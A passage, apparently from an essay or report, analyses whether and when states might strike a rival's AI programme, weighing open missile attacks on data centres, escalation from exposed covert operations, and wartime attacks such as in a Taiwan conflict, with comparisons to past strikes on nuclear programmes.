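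Open strikes are a much larger step. If missiles hit data centres on American or Chinese soil, the victim would know who had fired them and would have nuclear weapons. In peacetime, states have bombed nuclear programmes only in countries much less able to retaliate. Delaney also notes that such strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside present norms, though strategic thinking can change fast. A smaller country that hosted important data centres for a great power would be more exposed, because an attacker could damage the programme without striking the great power's own territory.

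War is the easiest of the three to deter because the harm it would cause is obvious. Mueller worries that a limited attack could grow into a war. A government might approve a covert operation believing that nobody would trace it, then be exposed and face pressure to escalate.

A state might also attack a rival's AI programme during a war that began for another reason. Mueller and Delaney both mention a conflict over Taiwan, in which either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. Most attacks on nuclear programmes before 2001 took place between states that were already fighting. An open attack on a great power's AI programme may therefore be most likely in wartime, and its timing would then have little to do with how close the programme was to a breakthrough.
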